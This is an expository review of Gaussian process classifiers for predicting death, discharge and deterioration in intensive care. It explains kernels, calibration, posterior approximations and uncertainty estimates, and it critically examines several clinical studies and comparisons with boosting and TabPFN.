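# Gaussian process models for risk prediction in intensive care and the use of their uncertainty estimates

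## What is being predicted, and what a Gaussian process offers

A Gaussian process (GP) is a statistical model that learns a function from examples. For each new input it returns a prediction and a variance, and the variance is larger where there are few examples. Since at least 2011, researchers have fitted GPs to intensive care unit (ICU) records to predict which patients will die, deteriorate or be ready for discharge. Meyfroidt, Güiza and colleagues (2011), in *Computerized prediction of intensive care unit discharge after cardiac surgery*, presented their model as the first use of a GP to predict length of stay in any area of medicine.

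The main appeal of a GP is the variance of its predictions. A conventional risk model might give a patient a 30% chance of dying. A GP can also indicate whether that estimate is based on hundreds of similar patients or hardly any. Anyone who wants to use such a model needs to check both whether about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk die and whether the variance is higher for patients whose predictions are likely to be wrong. Good results on one check are little evidence of good results on the other.

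### The records

Bedside monitors measure heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen continuously, and the hospital's software stores some of the readings. The Leuven unit that Meyfroidt and colleagues studied stored one reading of each signal per minute, or 240 in four hours. Laboratory values exist only when somebody draws blood, typically a few times a day, and many tests are never done.

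Most of the research uses MIMIC, a public database of intensive care records from one Boston hospital. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, built a standard set of prediction tasks from its third version, MIMIC-III, with 42,276 ICU stays by 33,798 patients and more than 31 million recorded events. One task is to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2024), in *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support*, counted the readings available for that task, covering 21,139 patients and 17 variables. Over the 48 hours, the average patient had 44 readings of heart rate, close to one an hour, but only 16 of temperature, 12 of glucose, 6 of blood pH and 3 of the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air. Capillary refill,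 the time a pressed fingertip takes to regain its colour, averaged 0.17 readings per patient, so more than four patients in five had none.

The gaps are informative, because a worried doctor orders more tests. They also cause problems for the many methods that need a table with a value in every cell. To use these methods, analysts divide the stay into hours and fill the blanks with guesses. *Differentiable latent structure discovery for interpretable forecasting in clinical time series* (Lerner, Feydy and colleagues, 2026) criticises this step as resource-intensive and a possible source of bias. Documentation habits also differ between institutions, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025) notes, so a model that has learned one hospital's pattern of gaps may not suit another.

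### The targets and the older scores

Death in hospital remains the most common target. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026), for example, predicts it from the newer MIMIC-IV records and chest X-rays. Definitions of deterioration vary. In the MIMIC-III benchmark, it means death within the next 24 hours, predicted repeatedly during the stay. In *Personalized Risk Scoring for Critical Care Prognosis using Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2016), Alaa, Yoon and colleagues study 6,321 patients on ordinary wards at a Los Angeles hospital, and the aim is to identify those whom staff should move to intensive care in time. *Learning to detect sepsis with a multitask Gaussian process RNN classifier* targets sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

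Discharge is a less straightforward target because it depends on a decision by staff as well as the patient's condition. In Leuven, senior doctors made the decision, and patients left between 11 a.m. and 7 p.m. Meyfroidt and colleagues also counted deaths in the ICU as discharges, including 11 of the 499 patients in their test group. *Individualized Risk Prognosis for Critical Care Patients* (2017) addresses when a stable patient on an ordinary ward can go home.

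Hospitals had risk scores long before they tried Gaussian process models. Most add up points for how far a patient's readings are from normal, often with points for age and earlier illness. APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), SAPS (Simplified Acute Physiology Score) and SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) are used in intensive care, MEWS (Modified Early Warning Score) and the Rothman index are used on the wards, and EuroSCORE estimates the risk of heart surgery. Meyfroidt and colleagues point out that the designers of scores such as APACHE and EuroSCORE wanted to compare groups of patients, for instance between hospitals, rather than to forecast for one person. The usual check on these scores also looks at groups. *Determinants of the calibration of SAPS II and SAPS 3 mortality scores*, a European study, uses among other things the standardised mortality ratio,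 which is the number of deaths that occurred divided by the number that the score predicted. A ratio above 1 means the score was too low overall, but the ratio can be exactly 1 even when the score greatly overestimates the risk for half the patients and underestimates it for the other half.

### What a Gaussian process is

*Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), the standard text, defines a Gaussian process (GP) in its chapter *Regression* as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint normal distribution. The collection might be a patient's temperature at every moment of a hospital stay. Before anyone has taken a reading, the model treats the temperatures at any five moments as one draw from a five-dimensional normal distribution. Since the same holds for any finite set of moments, the GP is in effect a probability distribution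 over whole temperature curves.

Two functions fix the distribution completely. One gives the mean at each input, and modellers often set it to zero, which here stands for the patient's usual temperature. The other is the kernel, k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at two inputs x and x′. A common choice is the squared exponential:

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{|x-x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

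Here σ_f is the standard deviation of the curve before any data are observed, and the length-scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs must be for the curve's values at them to be nearly uncorrelated.

Now suppose there are n readings, y, each equal to the true value plus independent noise of variance σ_n². Write K for the n-by-n table of kernel values between every pair of reading times, k∗ for the list of kernel values between a new time x∗ and the n reading times, and I for the identity matrix. The true value at x∗ then has a normal distribution, the posterior, with

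$$\text{mean} = k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y$$

$$\text{variance} = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. Nearby readings generally get more weight, and readings that duplicate one another share their weight. The variance is k(x∗, x∗), its value without any data, minus the reduction the readings provide.

If a patient's only reading is 1 °C above their usual temperature, and the model has a length-scale of 4 hours, σ_f of 1 °C and a noise variance of 0.1, the formulas predict a temperature 0.80 °C above usual two hours later, with a standard deviation of 0.54 °C. Twelve hours after the reading, the predicted temperature is 0.01 °C above usual with a standard deviation of 1.00 °C, almost the same as without the reading.

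The readings y appear in the formula for a GP's mean but not in the formula for its variance, which depends on where the data lie. With the kernel fixed, three readings that contradict each other therefore give the same error bar as three readings at the same inputs that agree. This is exact for regression with normal noise. A yes-or-no outcome such as death needs an approximation, in which the outcomes do have some effect on the variance.

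The error bars also depend on the kernel. Rasmussen and Williams generate data from a GP with a length-scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then refit the data with the wrong length-scale. At 0.3, the estimated noise falls to 0.00005, the curve bends to pass through every point, and the error bars widen quickly between points. At 3, the estimated noise rises to 0.89, and the model treats real variation in the curve as noise. In that example, the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data averaged over all the curves the kernel allows, is clearly higher at the right length-scale. Maximising it is the usual way to choose a kernel's settings. But this only finds the best settings for the chosen kernel, and the error bars from an unsuitable kernel look just as exact as those from a good one.

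### Over time or over patients

Nothing in the formulas requires x to be a time. Let each x be a list of one patient's features instead, such as age, lowest blood pressure and average heart rate, and let y record whether that patient died. The kernel now compares patients, and the prediction for a new patient leans on the outcomes of similar ones. (A further step turns the unbounded value of the function into a probability between 0 and 1.)

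Alaa and colleagues sort patients into subtypes and use a GP over time to model each subtype's vital signs and laboratory values. *Individualized Risk Prognosis for Critical Care Patients* takes a similar approach with a multitask GP, which models several measurements together. Meyfroidt and colleagues instead use a GP over patients. They summarize the first four hours of each stay, for example by the mean and variance of heart rate in each of six 40-minute stretches, and their GP compares patients on those summaries and on admission, drug and laboratory data.

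The variance means something different in each design. In a GP over time, a large variance at 3 a.m. means that nobody has measured this patient's blood pressure recently. In a GP over patients, it means that the training data include few patients like this one. A model can therefore give a narrow band around every vital sign of a patient whose disease does not occur in its training data. The distinction also matters for published results. In a cohort of 1,008 patients with septic shock, Lerner and colleagues found that 96% of later measurements fell inside their model's forecast intervals, against 84% for a simpler GP. This is good evidence about forecasts of blood pressure, creatinine (a marker of kidney function) and the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, but not about anyone's risk of death. Many papers on "Gaussian processes" in intensive care deal with only one of the two designs,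 and readers have to check which.

### Judging a predicted risk

Discrimination is the ability to rank patients by risk. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. At an AUROC of 0.80, the patient who died had the higher predicted risk in 80 of 100 such pairs, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, observe that dividing every risk by 100 leaves it unchanged, though the sickest patient on the ward would then have a predicted risk below 1%. A model with a high AUROC can also badly underestimate the risk for some patients. The best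 benchmark model of Harutyunyan and colleagues for death within 24 hours had an AUROC of 0.91, but for a few patients its predicted risk was still low in the last hour of life.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcomes. *Early Risk Stratification for 30-Day Mortality After In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* gives the example that about 70% of its patients with a predicted risk of 70% should die. Two numbers summarise calibration, and both use the log odds of a risk p, log(p/(1−p)).

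The calibration intercept measures whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall. It is the constant in a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log odds of the predictions, with the slope fixed at 1. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means the risks are too high. If a model predicts a 20% risk for every patient in a unit and 10% die, the intercept is −0.81. The calibration slope comes from the same regression with the slope allowed to vary. One is ideal, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and no other error, 75% of patients with a predicted risk of 90% die, as do 25% of those with a predicted risk of 10%.

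Both numbers can be ideal while the predicted risks in the middle of the range are wrong, so Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, also want a curve of observed against predicted risk. They cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without. In a unit where one patient in ten dies, it takes about 2,000 patients to observe 200 deaths.

The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with death as 1 and survival as 0, and lower is better. If the predicted risk is 80%, the squared difference is 0.04 for a patient who dies and 0.64 for one who survives. The score is hard to interpret without the death rate. In the cardiac arrest study, 68% of patients died, so a model that predicted a 68% risk for everyone would score about 0.22. The study's model scored 0.186.

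These measures evaluate only the predicted risk, not the GP's variance, and two patients can have the same predicted risk for different reasons. Lindenmeyer and colleagues distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however many patients the model learns from. For example, two people of the same age may arrive with the same pneumonia and the same readings, and only one of them dies. This uncertainty depends on which variables the model uses, so adding a new blood test might reduce it, but adding ten thousand more records would not. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having seen too few similar patients, as when the first case of a rare poisoning arrives, and more records of that kind would reduce it. A predicted risk of 50% may mean that half of a thousand similar patients died, or that there were no similar patients and the model has fallen back on its starting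 assumption.

Calibration cannot distinguish these cases because it averages over everyone with the same predicted risk. Van Calster and colleagues describe a stricter standard, strong calibration, which requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of patient features. In their 2024 guidance, they relate it to epistemic uncertainty. They consider it unachievable in practice.

### The case for Gaussian processes

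Advocates make four claims for GPs in intensive care. The claim about irregular measurement times applies to GPs over time, and the other three apply mainly to GPs over patients, so not all four should be attributed to a model with a single GP.

- GPs work with small datasets. Meyfroidt and colleagues trained on 461 patients and reached an AUROC of 0.758 on 499 later ones for discharge the day after surgery. EuroSCORE reached 0.726, and the gap was well within chance (p = 0.286), although the paper's conclusion calls the GP significantly better. They report that the GP also beat logistic regression, random forests and other methods in development, without giving the figures. Against the claim stands a general warning from Van Calster and colleagues in 2019 that flexible models overfit small datasets, and that with too few patients it can be reasonable to build no model. Large datasets are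 a difficulty of their own, since the main computation grows with the cube of the number of examples. Going from 461 patients to 21,139 multiplies it nearly 100,000 times.

- GPs accept measurements at irregular times. This one follows from the definition: any finite set of times will do, so a GP over time needs no hourly grid and no filling in. A GP over patients has no such advantage if its features come from a table. Meyfroidt and colleagues had to replace missing numbers with the average for all patients and draw straight lines across gaps in the monitor signals.

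- GPs give calibrated risks. Meyfroidt and colleagues called theirs the only well calibrated model in the comparison, on the strength of plots and of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed numbers in groups of patients. Van Calster and colleagues advise against that test, partly because it has little power to detect poor calibration, and a group with 149 next-day discharges falls short of their 200. The Brier score was 0.179. Giving all 499 patients the group's discharge rate of 30% would have scored 0.21, so the gain was real and modest.

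- GPs become unsure far from known patients. For regression the formula guarantees it: away from the data, the variance climbs back to its starting value. But "far" means far according to the kernel, and a kernel that gives little weight to the feature that makes a patient unusual will put that patient close to the rest. Lindenmeyer and colleagues call for kernel-based methods because two popular alternatives failed them. Their Bayesian neural networks and ensembles of networks predicted death in MIMIC-III with an AUROC of about 0.87 and good calibration, and badly underestimated the epistemic uncertainty for patients unlike the training data. That counts against those networks, and leaves open whether a GP on the same records would do better.

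## Building a Gaussian process classifier from patient features

A GP classifier takes a vector of numerical features for each patient and returns a predicted risk and a latent variance. Building one requires a kernel to compare patients' features, a link function to turn the latent function into a probability, and an approximation method, because the exact posterior for a binary outcome has no closed form. Some of these choices barely change the predicted risk but greatly change the variance, so a mistake in them can easily go unnoticed.

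### Features and kernel

The first step is to reduce hours of monitor readings to a fixed set of features. Rinta-Koski, Särkkä and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian process classification for prediction of in-hospital mortality among preterm infants*, took the mean and standard deviation of heart rate, blood oxygen and three blood pressure signals over the first hours of life. They added birth weight, gestational age and two standard severity scores for newborns, SNAP-II and SNAPPE-II, for a total of 14 features per infant. They left out rates of change because the signals were too sparse and noisy.

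The kernel then has to compare these lists. A single length-scale will not do, because a difference of 4 means almost nothing for age in years and a great deal for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The usual solution is one length-scale per feature:

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(x_i-x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\right)$$

Suppose the length-scale is 20 years for age and 2 mmol/L for lactate. Two patients who differ only by ten years of age then have latent values with a correlation of 0.88. Two who differ only in lactate, at 2 and 6 mmol/L, have a correlation of 0.14, so the outcome of one has little effect on the prediction for the other. Giving each feature its own length-scale is called automatic relevance determination, because a feature with a very long length-scale has almost no effect on the correlation.

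Length-scales also have to grow with the number of features. If 20 unrelated features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a length-scale of 1, the squared distance between two random patients averages 40, and the correlation at that distance is about two in a billion. *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2008) describes this limit, where patients are so far apart that the model treats each one separately. At the opposite limit, where length-scales are very long, the model treats all patients as the same.

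Fourteen length-scales are a lot to set by maximising the marginal likelihood when the data contain only a few dozen deaths. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization*, argue that GPs overfit more than is commonly believed. The theory behind maximising the marginal likelihood assumes plenty of data, and the search often stops at a poor local optimum. Johnson and colleagues still recommend the method, provided that the modeller searches on a logarithmic scale and tries several kernels. Rinta-Koski's group instead averaged the predictions over many plausible settings, so that the predictions reflected uncertainty about the length-scales.

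### From latent function to predicted risk

The probit link turns a patient's latent value f into a probability of death, Φ(f), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A latent value of 0 gives a probability of 50%, −1 gives 16% and −2 gives 2.3%. The logistic function is a common alternative. The two are similar near zero, but the probit approaches 0% and 100% faster, so an unexpected death has more influence on a probit model.

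Training never pins f down exactly. It leaves a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the latent variance, and the predicted risk is the average of Φ(f) over that distribution. The average has a simple form. Φ(f) is the chance that f plus a standard normal random number comes out above zero. If f itself is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the sum is normal with mean μ and variance 1 + σ², and the chance that it exceeds zero is

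$$\text{predicted risk} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

Kuss and Rasmussen, in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, give the same formula. For a patient with μ = −1.5, the predicted risk is Φ(−1.34), or 9%, if the latent variance is 0.25, and Φ(−0.67), or 25%, if the latent variance is 4. Although μ is the same in both cases, the greater uncertainty pulls the predicted risk towards 50%, as it always does.

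A patient with μ = −0.67 and no latent variance has the same predicted risk, 25%, as the patient with μ = −1.5 and a latent variance of 4. The first patient's risk estimate has no uncertainty, whereas the central 95% of the second patient's latent distribution runs from −5.4 to 2.4, which corresponds to risks from nearly zero to 99%. Neither a calibration check nor a doctor who sees only "25%" on a screen can distinguish the two patients.

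### Far from the data

Most GP software sets the prior mean to zero by default. For a patient unlike anyone in the training data, μ then returns to 0, and the formula gives 50% whatever the variance. In a unit where 13% of patients die, that is nearly four times the average risk, and a doctor could easily mistake this result of the default setting for a sign of high risk.

The remedy is to choose a prior mean that makes the model predict the death rate, here 13%, for a patient far from the data. With no latent variance, that mean would be −1.13. But such a patient has the full prior variance, and with a prior variance of 3 a mean of −1.13 gives Φ(−1.13/√(1+3)) = Φ(−0.56), or 29%. The mean has to be twice that, −2.25, to give 13%. Anyone who later changes the prior variance has to change the mean as well.

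Changing the kernel is another solution. Rinta-Koski's group kept the zero mean but added a constant term and a linear term to the squared exponential. The constant term represents a level shared by all infants. This level is estimated from the data, so it still applies to an infant unlike any of the others. The linear term continues a trend, such as rising risk with falling birth weight, beyond the lightest infant in the data, which is sensible if the trend does continue.

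### Approximating the posterior

A yes-or-no outcome makes the posterior skewed rather than normal. When a patient dies, the probit link removes most of the density at negative latent values and leaves the density at positive values almost unchanged. The common methods all replace this posterior with a normal distribution, but differ in which one they choose.

Laplace's method centres the normal distribution on the peak of the posterior and sets its width from the curvature there. Expectation propagation (EP) cycles through the patients, one at a time, until the mean and variance of each latent value match what the true link would give for that patient. Variational methods find the normal distribution closest to the posterior, using a measure that heavily penalises placing probability where the posterior has almost none, so the result tends to be too narrow.

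Kuss and Rasmussen illustrate the problem with a single case that can be worked out exactly. Suppose a patient's latent value has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, and the patient dies. The exact posterior has a mean of 3.9 and a standard deviation of 3.1, and EP reproduces both. Laplace's method gives 1.9 and 2.3, because it centers its approximation on the peak of the posterior, which is skewed and peaks well below its mean. For a second, identical patient, the exact risk of death is 91%, while EP gives 88% and Laplace's method gives 77%. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the exact risk is 67%, EP agrees, and Laplace's method gives 65%.

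The errors grow with the number of patients. Kuss and Rasmussen compared the methods on telling handwritten 3s from 5s, and for one training example EP gave a probability below 0.1% while Laplace's method gave about 18%. Long sampling runs, which converge on the right answer, agreed with EP. Nickisch and Rasmussen extended the comparison to more methods and six datasets. The table gives their findings for posteriors that are far from normal.

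| Method | Latent mean | Latent variance | Predicted risks | Running time (Laplace = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | much too close to zero | too small | too close to 50% | 1 |
| Expectation propagation | accurate | accurate | accurate | 10 |
| Variational (closest normal distribution) | slightly too far from zero | too small | slightly too extreme | 150 |
| Variational (bound on each patient's term) | far off, in a direction that depends on the link | severely too small | too extreme | 8 |
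| Sampling | reference | reference | reference | over 500 |

It is less clear how much of this matters for hospital data. Kuss and Rasmussen tested six datasets, two of them medical (diabetes and breast cancer). On both, the predictions from Laplace's method and EP were almost equally informative about the outcomes (0.252 against 0.253 bits per patient for diabetes). This is probably because patients with similar features often have different outcomes, which favours a small latent scale, where the two methods agree.

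The latent values still differed between EP and Laplace's method. On the diabetes data, EP's vector of latent means was 1.6 times as long, although each method had also chosen its own kernel settings. Nickisch and Rasmussen explain that the predicted risk depends on the latent mean μ and variance σ² only through the ratio μ/√(1+σ²), so a method that shrinks both can still return a sensible risk. Good risk predictions are therefore not evidence that the latent variance is right. EP's extra computation is easier to justify when the variance will be used than when only the risk is needed.

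### Rare outcomes and large cohorts

Laplace's method also shows how much each outcome contributes to the variance:

$$\sigma^2 = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+W^{-1})^{-1} k_*$$

This is the regression formula with the constant noise variance replaced by W⁻¹, which has a separate value for each patient. With the probit link, this variance is 1.6 for a patient with a latent value of 0. At a latent value of −2, where the risk is 2.3%, it is 1.1 for a patient who dies and 8.8 for one who survives, so a survivor whose predicted risk was already low adds little information.

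Where deaths are rare, a dataset holds less information than its number of patients suggests. Reducing the latent variance from 3 to 0.25 takes about 32 identical survivors at a latent value of −2, but only about six patients at a latent value of 0. As data accumulate, the latent variance therefore falls more slowly for low-risk patients, and it is smallest for patients with a risk near 50%. Nickisch and Rasmussen's one-dimensional example also has the least uncertainty at the boundary between the two classes. A rule that flags patients by latent variance alone could therefore miss those whose outcome is hardest to predict.

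Balancing the classes by copying patients who died, a common practice in machine learning when outcomes are rare, makes the predicted risks too high. If 9% of patients die, copying them until they equal the survivors in number multiplies the odds of death by about 10, so a patient with a true risk of 2% gets a prediction of 17%. In a GP, it also shrinks the latent variance, because the model treats each copy as another patient. A suitable prior mean handles the imbalance without duplicating data.

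Exact fitting becomes too slow for large cohorts. *Scalable Variational Gaussian Process Classification* (Hensman and Matthews, 2014) combined a variational method with inducing points, which here are a few hundred invented patients. The model keeps a normal distribution over the latent values of these patients and uses it to make every prediction. Fitting moves the invented patients to wherever they best explain the data. It can also process the records in small batches, and Hensman and Matthews applied it to problems with millions of records. For the 21,139 stays in the MIMIC-III mortality task, 200 inducing points cut the main computation by a factor of about 11,000.

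The inducing-point approximation is less accurate for unusual patients. If no inducing point lies near a small group of patients, the model gives them close to the full prior variance, even if the training data include dozens of them. Their latent variance then depends on both where the fitting procedure put its 200 inducing points and how many such patients the hospital has seen.

### The Leuven study

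Meyfroidt and colleagues built their model of next-day discharge on 461 patients from 2007 and tested it on 499 admitted between March 2008 and January 2009. They fitted a separate GP to each of five groups of features and then combined them.

Of the models built on a single type of data, the one using admission data had the highest AUROC, at 0.730. Admission data included the medical history and the day of the week. Summaries of the monitor signals gave 0.710, drugs and fluids 0.690, the detailed time series 0.670 and laboratory values 0.640. The combined model reached 0.758, so four hours of intensive care data raised the AUROC by only 0.028 over a model using information that staff could have entered before the patient arrived.

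The Brier score was 0.179, against 0.324 for EuroSCORE. EuroSCORE's result is worse than the 0.25 that comes from predicting 50% for every patient. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of surgery, and its scale has no natural connection with next-day discharge. For a second task, predicting the exact day of discharge, the researchers first fitted a line from EuroSCORE to length of stay on the 2007 patients, but they describe no such step for the next-day task. The Brier scores are therefore weak evidence about which model is better. The AUROC does not depend on the scale, and the difference in AUROC could be due to chance.

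The comparison with staff was more original. Four hours after each admission, a window on the bedside computer prompted the nurse and the doctor to enter the probability that the patient would be discharged the next day. The prompt reappeared every 15 minutes until they answered. The researchers discarded answers given more than six hours after admission.

| Compared with | Patients | AUROC, GP against staff | Brier score, GP against staff |
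|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 396 | 0.769 against 0.695 (p = 0.018) | 0.177 against 0.245 (p < 0.001) |
| Doctors | 159 | 0.777 against 0.758 (p = 0.719) | 0.166 against 0.216 (p = 0.055) |

So the GP ranked patients better than the nurses did, and its discrimination did not differ significantly from the doctors'. With only 159 answers, the study could have missed a real difference in either direction. The staff had up to two hours more information than the GP. The researchers point out that the staff may also have put off answering about the difficult patients.

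The GP predicted the exact day of discharge correctly for 40% of the 499 patients, compared with 19% for EuroSCORE. It predicted too many next-day discharges and underestimated long stays. The researchers attribute these errors to the small number of long-staying patients in the 2007 data, which they say made predictions for such patients more uncertain. A GP's variance should be larger for these patients, but the researchers did not test the variance on them or any others.

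Their handling of missing data would have complicated such a test. Only about 5% of the values were missing overall, but lung function tests from before surgery were missing for 31% to 87% of patients, depending on the test, and blood loss during the operation was missing for half. The researchers report that filling the gaps with normal healthy values instead of averages made no significant difference to the results, but this applies to the predicted risks, not the variance. Filling a gap with an average moves a patient towards the middle of the training data, where the variance is smaller because many other patients are close by. The patients with the most missing data could thus have had some of the smallest variances.

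### Preterm infants in Helsinki

Rinta-Koski and colleagues studied a rarer outcome, death in hospital among infants weighing less than 1,500 g at birth. Helsinki University Hospital admitted 2,059 such infants between 1999 and 2013. The study used the 598 who survived the first 72 hours and had complete records for that period, of whom 53 (9%) later died. The researchers used Laplace's method and eightfold cross-validation, testing on each eighth of the infants in turn after training on the rest.

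With the first 48 hours of data, the GP reached an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.875 for SNAPPE-II alone and 0.949 for a linear probit model on the same features. The researchers built the linear model in the same GP software by keeping only the constant and linear terms of the kernel, so the comparison isolates the effect of the nonlinear part. That part added nothing with 36 hours of data or more, but with only 12 hours the full GP was slightly ahead, at 0.924 against 0.916. Replacing the squared exponential with other nonlinear kernels made no notable difference.

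The AUROC also makes the model seem better at detecting deaths than it was. At 48 hours, the model's sensitivity was 46% and its specificity was 97.5%, so it flagged about 25 of the 53 infants who died and about 13 who lived. Its accuracy was 93%, against 91% for predicting that every infant survives. The researchers argue that the low sensitivity is acceptable because a false prediction of death could lead doctors to withhold treatment. That is a fair point about where to put the cut-off, but it makes calibration more important, and the paper contains no calibration curve or Brier score. The researchers chose a GP partly because it can indicate certainty, but they report no variances.

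The result is also limited because the study included only infants who lived to 72 hours, even in the test of the 12-hour model. A doctor at 12 hours does not know which infants will live that long.

### A Gaussian process chosen from 25 models

In *Machine Learning Models for Sepsis*, Ristori, Ruffini and colleagues (2026) compared 25 algorithms with default settings on each of six outcomes. Their data covered 477 patients at a hospital in Rome, 351 of whom had sepsis or septic shock. The GP classifier performed best at predicting admission to intensive care, which occurred in 47 patients.

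The paper gives two AUROCs for the model. The abstract, the main results and the discussion of which features mattered all report 0.70, but one sentence in the results reports 79%. The only table describes the patients and has no AUROCs to check these against. The 0.70 figure is better supported because it appears repeatedly and the paper uses it to explain why each feature had little influence.

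There were too few admissions to intensive care for the difference to matter much. The researchers chose among the 25 algorithms on a validation set of a few dozen patients, which would have included about four admissions. The test set would have included about nine. By the usual approximation, an AUROC of 0.70 measured on nine admissions has a standard error of about 0.10, so the data are compatible with 0.79 and, barely, with chance. A GP performed best of the 25, but with so few admissions this is hardly evidence in favour of GPs.

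### Against boosting and pretrained models

Gradient boosting has long been the leading method for tables of patient features. It adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Since 2025 its rival has been TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of synthetic datasets. A user gives it the whole training table along with the new patients, and it returns predictions without any fitting. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, which presented the current design in 2025, reports that it beat all earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. TabPFN resembles a GP, in which the kernel defines the prior. As Johnson and colleagues explain, the network approximates Bayesian prediction under the prior that its synthetic datasets define.

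TabPFN's lead over other models has mostly disappeared on clinical data. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN 2.5 with twelve other models on twelve tasks, most of them about cancer. The best other model for each task was ahead of TabPFN on ten tasks, and it was a form of gradient boosting on eleven. Most differences in AUROC were within 0.02. TabPFN typically took five and a half times as long to run. None of the twelve other models was a GP.

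Other results favour the pretrained model. In a 2026 study of acute kidney injury, *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model*, TabPFN had the highest AUROC and a calibration slope close to 1. Tree-based models had slightly lower AUROCs, and linear and kernel-based models were further behind. Newer versions may also do better than the one Shaktah's group tested. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 had a higher mean AUROC than CatBoost, a leading boosting program, on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. Researchers used to choose GPs for small datasets, and intensive care researchers now choose TabPFN for the same reason. *In-hospital testing of NIVPredict*, which tests a tool that predicts whether breathing support through a mask will succeed, uses TabPFN because critical care studies tend to produce small and medium-sized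 datasets.

Direct comparisons between GPs and TabPFN come mostly from regression problems outside medicine. In *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN had much better calibrated intervals than a GP on one engineering problem with ten examples per input variable. With forty, the GP improved dramatically and TabPFN only modestly. Johnson and colleagues ran 3,170 simulations on engineering problems and concluded that a carefully fitted GP can beat such pretrained models on accuracy, uncertainty and the computation needed for prediction. Their classifier avoids the approximations described above by turning each yes-or-no label into a number and using ordinary GP regression.

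*TabPFN* (2025) compared the network with GP regression and found that, away from the training data, the GP's predictions soon returned to the prior mean, while TabPFN's stayed near the last observed level and had a wider spread. For a patient slightly sicker than any in the training data, the last observed level is probably the better guess. It is less clearly better for a patient with an unfamiliar disease.

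A comparison of a GP classifier, gradient boosting and TabPFN on the same intensive care patients would help a hospital choose a model. The engineering studies are no substitute, and Shaktah's group did not test GPs. Current evidence on discrimination gives little reason to prefer a GP, since a linear model matched it in Helsinki. But boosting and TabPFN normally return a single probability for a yes-or-no outcome, so they cannot distinguish between the two patients at 25% described earlier, whereas a GP can if its latent variance is reliable.

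## Putting a Gaussian process on top of a neural network

The GP classifiers described so far compare patients on features that researchers chose by hand, such as the mean and standard deviation of heart rate. Two patients with the same values for these features count as identical, even if one is improving and the other is getting worse. Deep kernel learning instead uses a neural network to turn the whole record into a short list of numbers. A GP compares patients on those numbers, and one training procedure fits both the network and the GP.

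These models usually rank patients by risk about as well as an ordinary neural network, but their variance is less dependable. Training a network to predict death does nothing to preserve the details that make a patient unusual. If they are lost, the GP can return a small variance for a patient unlike any in the training data.

### From record to prediction

In *Deep Kernel Learning for Mortality Prediction in the Face of Temporal Shift*, Rios and Abu-Hanna (2021) built a model of this kind for the MIMIC-III mortality task. Its input is a table with 48 rows, one per hour, and 76 columns. The columns hold the 17 clinical variables, with categorical variables such as coma scores spread over several columns, and flags marking values that the software filled in by copying the previous hour.

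A recurrent network reads the rows in order and updates a running summary after each one. This one reads the stay both forwards and backwards. A further layer combines the two summaries for each hour, and the average over all the hours is the patient's feature vector, g(x). The GP then applies an ordinary squared exponential kernel to these vectors:

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{|g(x)-g(x')|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

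Other models use a transformer, which relates every entry in the record to every other entry instead of reading them in order. The rest of the model works the same way, usually with inducing points to keep the computation manageable. Rios and Abu-Hanna studied how well the predicted risks remained accurate for later patients, and left evaluating the uncertainty estimates to future work.

Training adjusts the network's weights and the kernel's settings together to maximise the marginal likelihood. For regression with n patients, its logarithm is

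$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,y^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log|K+\sigma_n^2 I| \;-\; \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The log marginal likelihood combines a term that measures how well the model fits the outcomes with a complexity penalty that depends only on how similar the patients are according to the kernel. For a yes-or-no outcome, training maximises a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. This bound also combines a fit term with a complexity penalty.

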